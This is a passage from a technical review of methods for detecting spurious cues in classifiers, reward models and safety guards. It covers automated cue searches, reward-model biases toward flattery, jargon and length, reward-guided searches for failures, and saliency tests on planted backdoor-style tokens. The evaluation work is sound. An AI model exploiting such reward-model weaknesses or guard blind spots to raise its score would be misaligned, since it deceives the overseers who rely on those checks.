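When RoBERTa saw only the action, its accuracy was five points lower on the test set without the listed words than on the one with unfamiliar norms, which suggests that it relied partly on those words. The comparison is loose because each split has its own training set and the unfamiliar norms are difficult in a different way. The gap shrank to one point when the input included the norm, situation and intention, so giving a classifier more relevant information may make it less dependent on single words.

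The accuracy of 0.99 is probably not a real success, because the workers tended to give moral actions pleasant consequences and immoral actions unpleasant ones. RoBERTa could therefore find the answer from the sentiment of the consequence. Accuracy stayed at 98% to 99% even when the consequence was the only thing added to the action. Emelin and colleagues point out that good actions often have good consequences in real life. But a classifier that relied on this would approve of a theft that turned out well.

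None of the three splits exposed this cue, because none removed it from the test set. A split can show that a classifier relies on a kind of cue without anyone listing each word, but someone still has to think of that kind of cue.

### How UNMASK searches for cues

*UNMASK* automates both the search for cues and the check on whether a classifier uses them. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes superficial patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by testing whether the text contains "politely" or has more than 300 words. A computer can apply these rules to the whole dataset without any judgement. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. On MNLI,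 a large collection of sentence pairs, the procedure produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after repairs and the removal of near-duplicates.

The next stage measures the association between a cue and a label. The odds ratio divides the odds of the label with the cue by the odds without it. In the invented "politely" dataset, the odds that a description is acceptable are 200/20 = 10 with the word and 300/480 = 0.625 without it, so the odds ratio is 16. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table of counts at least this lopsided if the cue and the label were unrelated.

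Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 of them would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The procedure therefore uses a stricter threshold, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It also holds back 30% of the examples and requires each rule to show a significant association and an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data. It then ranks the remaining rules by a combination of their odds ratio, how common the cue is, and how well it predicts the label, and keeps the top ten.

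The next step, a quick screen, is the first to use a trained classifier. It tests the classifier on examples that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it, like the 20 descriptions that are polite but unacceptable. A classifier that uses the cue should give these examples the associated label too often. All ten MNLI rules passed this screen for both classifiers tested, so it didn't narrow the list.

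The main check uses edits. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the procedure calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(associated label | edited text) − *p*(associated label | original text).

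It counts a cue as used if the average Δ*p* is below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test comparing each text with its edited version gives a *p*-value below 0.01. In the "politely" example, Δ*p* would be strongly negative for the word-based classifier and about zero for the deed-based one.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94 and the cue was gone in 98. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees, which is cheap compared with writing and checking a test suite by hand.

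### What it found in sentence pairs and film reviews

In MNLI, a classifier must decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which spurious cues each uses. The check confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs. The table shows five of the cues.

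| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p* for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
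| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of an association is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it. The cue with the lowest odds ratio in the table was confirmed for both models, while the cue with the highest was confirmed for neither. BERT and RoBERTa also differed even though they learned from the same data, so a developer who replaces the underlying model has to repeat the check.

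The researchers conclude that neither model uses the strongest cue, but I would need more evidence to believe it. The cue is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of texts. The researchers estimate the test's statistical power at 0.34, which means it would miss a real effect about two times in three. The average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as the drops for some of the confirmed cues.

Rediscovering known cues is also a fairly easy test of a search method. GPT-4o was very likely trained on papers about the cues in MNLI, so it may have recalled some of them instead of finding them in the examples.

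As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews. The top candidates were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Only 13 of the 20 candidates appeared in enough reviews to test, and none passed. The average change in probability was less than one percentage point. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

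The control shows that the check doesn't confirm every strong association, but not that the classifier ignores "terrible". The edits had to keep negative reviews negative, so the edited text still contained other signs of a bad opinion. The control also used only one model and one training run.

### Identity terms and insults in toxic comments

The CivilComments results are the most relevant to norm classifiers. Annotators had labeled which comments mention any of eight identity groups, but the search did not use those labels. Six of its ten rules still contained identity terms, and together those six covered Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people, white people and LGBTQ people. The search missed only the male and female groups.

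A simpler search, which ranks single words by how strongly they are associated with the toxic label, found none of the eight. Its top ten words were all insults. A rule can combine many less common words, such as the names of several religions, into one cue, which probably explains much of the difference.

BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues. Edits that removed religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average, and edits that removed mentions of race lowered it by 46. These figures overstate the effect of each cue, because the edits removed all the listed cues in a comment at once. If a comment mentions both religion and race, the drop counts towards both. In a stricter test, each edit removed only one cue, and every cue except interjections still passed for BERT.

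The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing words like "idiot" and "stupid". These words are relevant to toxicity, so "spurious" describes them poorly, but they aren't sufficient evidence of it, since "I felt stupid" is not an insult. The procedure can show that a classifier uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

The same rules can help repair the classifier. The researchers grouped the training comments by cue and label, took equal numbers from each group, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on them. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, counting toxic and harmless comments about each identity as separate groups. It rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work that used hand-labelled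 groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Erasing the cues from BERT's hidden states, a method covered later, raised worst-group accuracy by only about half as much.

Another repair method trains a small model on the cues alone, so that the main classifier is less likely to learn them. With this method, the rules from *UNMASK* led to higher accuracy than the simpler searches on harmless comments about all eight groups, by up to 6.1 points, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. The classifier flagged fewer harmless mentions of each group but missed more abuse of it. Developers might not accept that tradeoff, and they would not see it in an overall accuracy figure.

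The procedure's biggest limit is that every cue has to be a rule a computer can apply to the text. Word lists, lengths and punctuation fit this form, but topic, tone and writing style mostly don't. If a moral-judgment model favoured text in the general style of one internet forum, this search would probably miss it. The search also starts from associations in the training data, so it can miss preferences the classifier inherited from the language model it was built on.

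### Known biases of reward models

Researchers have studied spurious cues in reward models more than in most other norm classifiers. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training adjusts its scores *r* so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). A score difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%.

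*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate the property, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewrites. Because the model produced both, any other changes it tends to make should affect both scores about equally.

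Three people also judged each pair, because a longer answer may be better. The researchers counted how often the reward model's preference differed from the human majority's, so a preference for lists did not count as an error if most of the judges shared it.

The four reward models and three general-purpose language models in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Flattery was mainly a problem for the general-purpose models, which chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

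The reward models' training data gives a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it only 54.4% of the time. The trained models had a much stronger preference. Across the five biases, the amount of the exaggerated property had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. A model can therefore rely heavily on a cue that is only weakly associated with people's choices in the training data, so developers shouldn't dismiss a candidate cue because its odds ratio is small.

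Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated bias lost to a better one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training pushed them too far the other way. Measuring people's preferences before the extra training can show which biases need correcting.

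Larger and newer models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* found biases related to length and overconfidence in strong reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. It also found less familiar biases, such as a preference for the writing style of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answer options.

Most repairs target biases that somebody has already named. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* covers five and says it is unclear how well its method would work on others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tries to work without a list of biases. It has a language model identify the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and write versions of answers that are better or worse in those qualities. It also pairs existing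 answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them as a tie, since neither is useful for that question. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4%. The method may reduce reliance on unknown cues, but it doesn't identify them.

### Explanations that have to predict the score

Language models can also describe possible biases in plain language, without executable rules. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours answers with made-up content and answers with redundant spacing, a cue that few people writing a test suite would have thought of. The paper also gives evidence that refining suggestions repeatedly works better than generating many at once and keeping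 the best.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. It reads a question and two answers, then writes short descriptions of what might have caused the reward model to score one answer higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

Each description can be tested with two edits. If the description is correct, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scored answer should lower its score. A separate language model makes the edits, which are meant to leave everything else unchanged.

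In training, the explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then writes several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and the edits show which candidates correctly predict the score changes. A second round of training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like the successful ones. The reward model does not change during training.

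He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table gives the percentage of explanations for which both predictions came true. The fixed-attribute method picks from a list of general properties written in advance. The ranges for RewardExplainer cover three explainer models.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
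| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 42.9–45.3 |

If an irrelevant edit raised or lowered the score at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests by chance. The fixed attributes did no better than chance. RewardExplainer did clearly better, but more than half of its explanations still failed, even though a change of any size in the right direction counted as a success. A developer should treat its output as a list of possible cues and run the edits on each one.

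Passing both tests doesn't prove that the reward model responds to the cue itself, either. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the weaker answer confusingly implied that cattle have wings before saying that they can't fly. To make the answer more direct, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start. The score rose by 2.7, which corresponds to a 94% probability of preferring the new version. But the addition also made a muddled answer clearer, so the reward model may have responded to the added clarity rather than the directness.

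To look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human preference and both edits had worked. Another language model then grouped what was left into six suspected biases:

- padding an answer without adding content
- formal or expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
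- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

Some of these cues are more specific than the usual categories of length and style, which makes them easier to test. The search wasn't completely open-ended, because about a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from collections that other researchers had built to display known biases, including the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Whether a stated confidence range is a superficial trick or useful information depends on whether it is accurate.

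He and colleagues also used the suspected biases to create new training pairs for the reward model, which raised its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. However, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for only about 2.5 points of the gain. For the Skywork model, the advantage over ordinary data was 0.4 points.

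### Searching with the model's own score

The methods so far start with existing texts or a guess about the cue, but a developer can also let the classifier's score guide the search. The simplest way is to score every possible one-token answer to a question and examine the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies this method to reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, and reports systematic differences between them. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of data. Some preferences therefore come from the underlying language model, and a search for associations in the preference data could miss them.

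Trying every answer is impossible for longer texts, so Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, build the text one token at a time. They look for good answers that get low scores and bad answers that get high ones.

To find an underrated good answer, they start with a language model trained to give good answers. At each step it proposes the *k* most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that gives the lowest reward:

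next token = the *v* among the *k* candidates that minimises *r*(question, text so far + *v*).

Another term in the formula keeps the text fluent. Every candidate token comes from a model that gives good answers, so the finished text should still be good even though the reward model scores it badly. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they reverse both parts, so that a language model trained to give bad answers proposes the tokens and the search picks the one with the highest reward. They count a failure when the new good answer scores below the original bad one, or when the new bad answer scores above the original good one.

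This search can reach texts that a fixed suite lacks because the score guides every step. With ten candidates per step, there are 10²⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens, far more than any suite could contain. The search scores only 10 × 20 = 200 partial texts, and each choice moves it towards something the particular model gets wrong. The writers of a fixed suite don't have this information, so they can easily miss an error that depends on one model's architecture or training. A chatbot trained on the reward also moves towards whatever scores highly, so the search may find weaknesses that the chatbot would later exploit.

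The experiments partly support this argument. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their guided search with random edits and with edits based on a list of attributes, using reward models trained on two collections of safety preferences. The guided search found both bad answers that scored too high and good answers that scored too low, while the other methods mostly failed to find the second kind. Two language models judged whether the answers were still good or bad, so the reward model may have been right in some of the supposed failures.

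Adding the failures to the training data made the reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

The same idea could work for a moral-judgment model. A search could start with "He stole the bicycle" and add words that raise the score for "acceptable". It would need a strict check that the added words don't change the meaning in a morally relevant way, because "and returned it to its rightful owner" might raise the score for a good reason.

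The search has other weaknesses. The reward model learned to score complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide. Picking the best token at each step can also miss a failure that appears only after several unpromising tokens, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model has no failures. As Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge, the search produces examples of failures but doesn't explain them. Someone still has to work out which words or properties in those texts caused the model's errors.

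## Saliency methods tested on planted cues

A saliency method, or feature attribution method, scores how much each input token contributed to one prediction. Software usually shows these scores as coloured highlights. If "politely" is highlighted in several sentences that a classifier wrongly accepts, the developer has a candidate cue without having to think of it beforehand.

However, the methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) applied four common methods to the same prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier. One gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

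### Four ways to score a token

An invented example shows where the differences come from. A classifier reads "He politely stole it", and *f* is its logit for "acceptable". The model represents each token *i* as a vector *x*ᵢ. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, but this example uses two. The vector is (4, 3) for "politely" and (1, 2) for "stole". The gradient *g*ᵢ measures how *f* would change if each number in *x*ᵢ rose slightly. It is (3, −4) for "politely" and (0, −1) for "stole".

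The gradient norm is the length of this gradient. The usual version, the L2 norm, is

scoreᵢ = ‖*g*ᵢ‖ = √(sum of the squared numbers in *g*ᵢ).

This gives √(9 + 16) = 5 for "politely" and 1 for "stole". The score measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which label the word favours.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results:

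scoreᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ.

For "stole" this is 0 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −2, which counts towards "unacceptable". For "politely" it is 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 = 0, as if the word had no effect.

That zero can be misleading. Suppose that scaling the vector for "politely" up from nothing raises the logit at first, but the logit levels off halfway. A little more or less of the word then makes no difference, although the word as a whole raised the logit by 3. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline *b*, an input that stands for missing information, such as all zeros or a row of mask tokens. It leads to the real input in *m* small steps:

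scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σ *g*ᵢ(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), summed over *k* = 1 to *m*.

With a baseline of zeros, the product of gradient and vector for "politely" is 6 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is 3.

LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many versions of the text with random words masked or deleted, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula to the results:

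*f*(version) ≈ *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is still there and 0 if it is not. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the word's score. Suppose the logit is 1 for the full sentence, −2 without "politely", 3 without "stole" and 0 without either. The formula then fits exactly with a weight of 3 for "politely" and −2 for "stole".

| Method | "politely" | "stole" |
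|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| LIME | 3 | −2 |

Three of the methods point to "politely" as the strongest influence, and gradient times input misses it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness of gradient methods and one of masking methods. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to a vector, whereas a real edit replaces a whole word. Masking words gives the model inputs unlike those in its training, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handles normal text. The next section covers a proof that some saliency methods cannot show whether a model uses a cue.

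### A test with a known answer

To compare the methods, researchers need a model whose cue they already know. Words that people mark as important can't serve as the answer key, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would choose. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore still considers the protocol of Bastings and colleagues important. It has six steps:

1. Choose a type of cue and invent tokens for it that never occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1".
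2. Copy random examples from a real dataset, insert the cue tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the cue, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger, and build a synthetic test set in the same way.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data.
4. Check that only the model trained on the mixed data can solve the synthetic test set.
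5. Use each saliency method to rank the tokens in the synthetic test examples.
6. Check whether the cue tokens are at the top of the ranking.

The fourth step establishes the ground truth. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the synthetic examples correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. Only the cue helps with these examples, so the models trained on the mixed data must be using it. Their accuracy on the original test data fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so they had also learned the real task.

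The researchers planted three types of cue:

- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" both occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the models could not treat a single token as the signal. Real cues can also depend on a combination of tokens. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", but "3" by itself doesn't mean that a review is bad.

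Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cue. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the cue's tokens. For example, if the cue consists of "#1" and "#0" and a method ranks them first and thirteenth, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 13. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

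### Results on toxic comments

One of the three datasets consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The table shows precision at *k*, for which a random ranking scores at most 0.07.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
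|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

On one dataset, the gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT but the worst of the four methods on the LSTM, while gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Across all three datasets, the gradient norm scored at least 0.87 on BERT, and gradient times input scored between 0.29 and 0.59. On the two datasets of film reviews, the gradient norm found single tokens at least 95% of the time on the LSTM, but its precision on two-token cues was only about 0.5. So a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model or type of cue will work on another.

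LIME's results for BERT show why a test with only single tokens is too easy. LIME found every single-token cue in the toxic comments, but for the token-in-context cue its precision was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77. It usually ranked one of that cue's two tokens near the top and the other far down the list, so a developer who looked only at the brightest highlights would see half of the cue.

Precision can also make a method look worse than it is. The gradient norm had a precision of 0.37 for single tokens on the LSTM, but the planted token's mean rank was 2, so it was usually close to the top. Someone looking at the three most highlighted words would probably have noticed it.

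Bastings and colleagues suggest that such a simple method works so well on BERT because the model's residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward and add it to the output, make the gradient less noisy. They did not test this explanation, but most current language models also have residual connections, which gives some reason to expect the result to carry over to them.

These figures come from a single training run per model, so a difference as small as 0.54 versus 0.56 is not meaningful. The gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is too large and too consistent across datasets to be an accident of one run. The planted cues are unusually easy to learn because they are new tokens that predict the label perfectly.

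### How much the settings matter

Each method has settings that software often fills in by default, and some of these settings determine whether the method works. For example, some implementations reduce a gradient to a single number by averaging its components instead of taking their norm, so positive and negative components cancel out. The gradient (3, −4) has a norm of 5 but an average of −0.5. On BERT, averaging reduced precision on the toxic comments from at least 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.46. Another research group had reported finding single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this to averaging.

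The choice of baseline made the biggest difference for integrated gradients on BERT. In long film reviews with a single planted token, precision was 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space at the end of an input. In short reviews, padding was the best of the three, at 0.79. With the mask baseline, taking gradients of the probability instead of the logit lowered precision for single tokens in toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 hardly helped.

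LIME needs enough altered versions of the text. On the same task, its precision rose from 0.67 with 100 versions to 0.98 with 1,000. It usually worked better on BERT when the researchers replaced words with the "unknown word" token instead of the mask token, perhaps because BERT's training on the classification task doesn't include mask tokens.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) avoids broken text by having a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. Its rankings scored 87% higher than LIME's on HateXplain, a collection of posts for hate speech detection. But keeping a sentence fluent often means changing a whole phrase, which spreads the importance over several words and makes it harder to single out one of them.

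Explaining a reward model also requires a baseline to stand in for the missing word. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) scores a token by replacing its vector with that of the padding token and measuring how much the reward falls. This calculation differs from integrated gradients, so the BERT results don't show that padding is a bad choice here. But they do suggest trying several replacements and distrusting any highlight that appears with only one.

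### Larger models and less obvious cues

Rare planted tokens remain easy to find. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) scored the words in film reviews by combining gradients with attention, and the planted tokens scored clearly higher than the ordinary words. Real cues are rarely as conspicuous, so more recent experiments have planted ordinary words instead.

A cue can control a classifier's output even when it is very rare in the training data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the name from the positive reviews into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When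 the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name.

They then tested whether saliency scores could separate the planted name from random names in the same reviews. LIME did this better than integrated gradients across four trained models. The researchers also introduced a method based on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one token to another. The method selects heads whose output favours one label over the other and traces that output back to its source tokens. It separated the names about as well as LIME and did better on a measure that matters when the right threshold is unknown. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. The experiment left out the gradient norm, which is the simplest method and was the best on BERT, so it is unclear whether the new method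 improves on it.

The most relevant evidence for norm classifiers comes from Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They compared saliency scores with the effects of edits, without planting any cues. In comments from CivilComments and a similar collection, they swapped identity terms, such as "black" for "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the identity terms received higher saliency scores in the comments where the swap changed the probability more. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and three general-purpose language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

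The L2 norm again did well for plain gradients and for gradient times input, where it replaces the sum. So did occlusion, which removes one token at a time and measures the change in output. Averaged versions were much worse, as in the planted-cue tests. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the researchers flagged the half of the race-related comments that had the highest gradient norms on identity terms. Swapping the terms changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. Asking a language model whether its own answers had depended on stereotypes worked far less well. Qwen3-4B's answer was yes for only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those predictions were less sensitive to the swap than the others.

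However, saliency did not reliably identify the least biased of several models. Swapping the terms on a small validation set predicted the ranking better and often took less compute. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment and integrated gradients took 1.8, compared with 0.24 for the plain gradient. A developer who already has a list of terms to swap has little reason to use saliency instead, except that it can draw attention to terms missing from the list.

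Wang and colleagues left out models that write down their reasoning before they answer, because the prediction then depends mainly on the reasoning and not directly on the input. Safety guards that reason before answering should have the same problem. A saliency method may highlight a phrase in the guard's own reasoning, and the developer would still have to find out which words in the prompt led to it.

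In two reward models with 8 billion parameters, a score related to saliency was a poor guide to which components affected the reward most. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split each model's rewards into contributions from its internal components, which add up exactly to the reward. Nadaf then swapped each component's output between a better and a worse answer to measure its actual effect. The rank correlation between contributions and effects was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, on about 695 pairs of answers each. One likely reason is that other components compensate for a change. Word-level saliency may do better, since these scores describe parts of the model and not words, but the results show that adding up exactly to the reward does not make scores a reliable guide to what affects it.

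### Safety guards that highlight words

Some guards produce highlights themselves. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a small guard that labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe and also labels each word. Both outputs use the same hidden states, and the largest version takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt, so the highlights take very little time to produce.

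GPT-4o-mini produced the word labels for training. The researchers asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one question always contained a false premise. If GPT-4o-mini gave the right verdict both times, they kept the words it named in both answers. This yielded word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. One human annotator labelled 50 prompts from each dataset and agreed with GPT-4o-mini moderately well (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

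On test prompts from the datasets it was trained on, the largest LEG model matched GPT-4o-mini's word labels with F1 scores of 66% to 80%. LIME, applied to a similar classifier, scored 18% to 33%. F1 combines the share of highlighted words that GPT-4o-mini also chose with the share of GPT-4o-mini's chosen words that the method highlighted. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show that LEG's highlights are a better guide to what the guard uses. If a classifier relied on "please" but GPT-4o-mini hadn't chosen that word, a method that correctly highlighted it would lose points.

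Islam and Surdeanu therefore also masked the highlighted words and ran the guard again. On the AEGIS2.0 collection, the guard's F1 score for unsafe prompts fell from 88% to 66% with one word masked and to 38% with three. They conclude that the highlights are faithful, meaning they show what the guard relies on. I think the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the highlighted words seem to matter. The researchers report no comparison with masking random words. Masking the harmful word can also make a prompt harmless, in which case even a perfect guard would change its answer and its F1 score would fall.

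More importantly for spurious cues, the test can't find words that affect the guard's decision but aren't highlighted. On another collection, WildGuardMix, the F1 score was still 78% after three words were removed, so the guard had other evidence for most unsafe prompts. That evidence could be other harmful words or something irrelevant, and the highlights don't show which. For example, an early version of HaloGuard treated Chinese text as unsafe. If it blocked a Chinese sentence about the weather, a word labeller trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini would probably highlight nothing, because none of the words are unsafe.

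The protocol of Bastings and colleagues could test this. A developer could plant a meaningless token in the guard's training prompts, leave it out of the word labels, and see whether the guard highlights it. I would expect it not to, because the word labels would train it to treat the token as irrelevant. To find spurious cues, a developer should therefore also run a saliency method on the guard's safe-or-unsafe output, and check any suspicious word by editing the prompt.

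### Length, style and word order

Methods that score words suit the planted cues so far, which were all words, but length is a property of the whole answer. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score for each word. A 300-word answer gains 3 points, enough to decide most comparisons, but removing one word changes the score by only 0.01. If the model instead gives a bonus to every answer over 250 words, removing one word from a 300-word answer changes nothing, and occlusion gives every word a score of zero. Integrated gradients can show a trace of such a threshold. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the scores for a planted length cue were spread over the region around and after the boundary, whereas a planted word stood out by itself. Someone who didn't already suspect length could easily mistake that pattern for a reaction to the words near the boundary.

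Models learn cues that are spread over a text. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite restaurant and other business reviews so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones. A BERT classifier trained on these reviews predicted the rating correctly 61% of the time when the pattern held and 42% when it was reversed. With Shakespeare's and Hemingway's styles instead, reversing the pattern lowered accuracy from 60% to 33%. On a formal review, a saliency method might highlight "exhibits", "remarkable" and "accompanied". Each word would be a correct clue to the formal style, but a developer could easily mistake them for three separate cues, or for signs of a positive opinion.

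Zhou and colleagues also planted a cue in which reviews with high ratings tended to mention a country and those with low ratings a city. BERT's accuracy fell from 65% to 38% when they reversed the pattern, even though the test reviews named countries and cities that the training reviews had not. The highlights in any one review would show a single place name, so a reader would have to compare highlights from many reviews to see the pattern.

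Highlights are more misleading when the cue is word order, because they can mark all the right tokens and still leave out the rule. The gradient norm found both tokens of the ordered pair in BERT nearly every time. But it highlights "#0" and "#1" whichever comes first, so the highlights don't show that the order determines the label. A developer might conclude that the classifier only needs both tokens to be present and delete one to check, when only swapping them would reveal that it had learned their order.

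## Where saliency fails: unknown cues, human readers and an impossibility theorem

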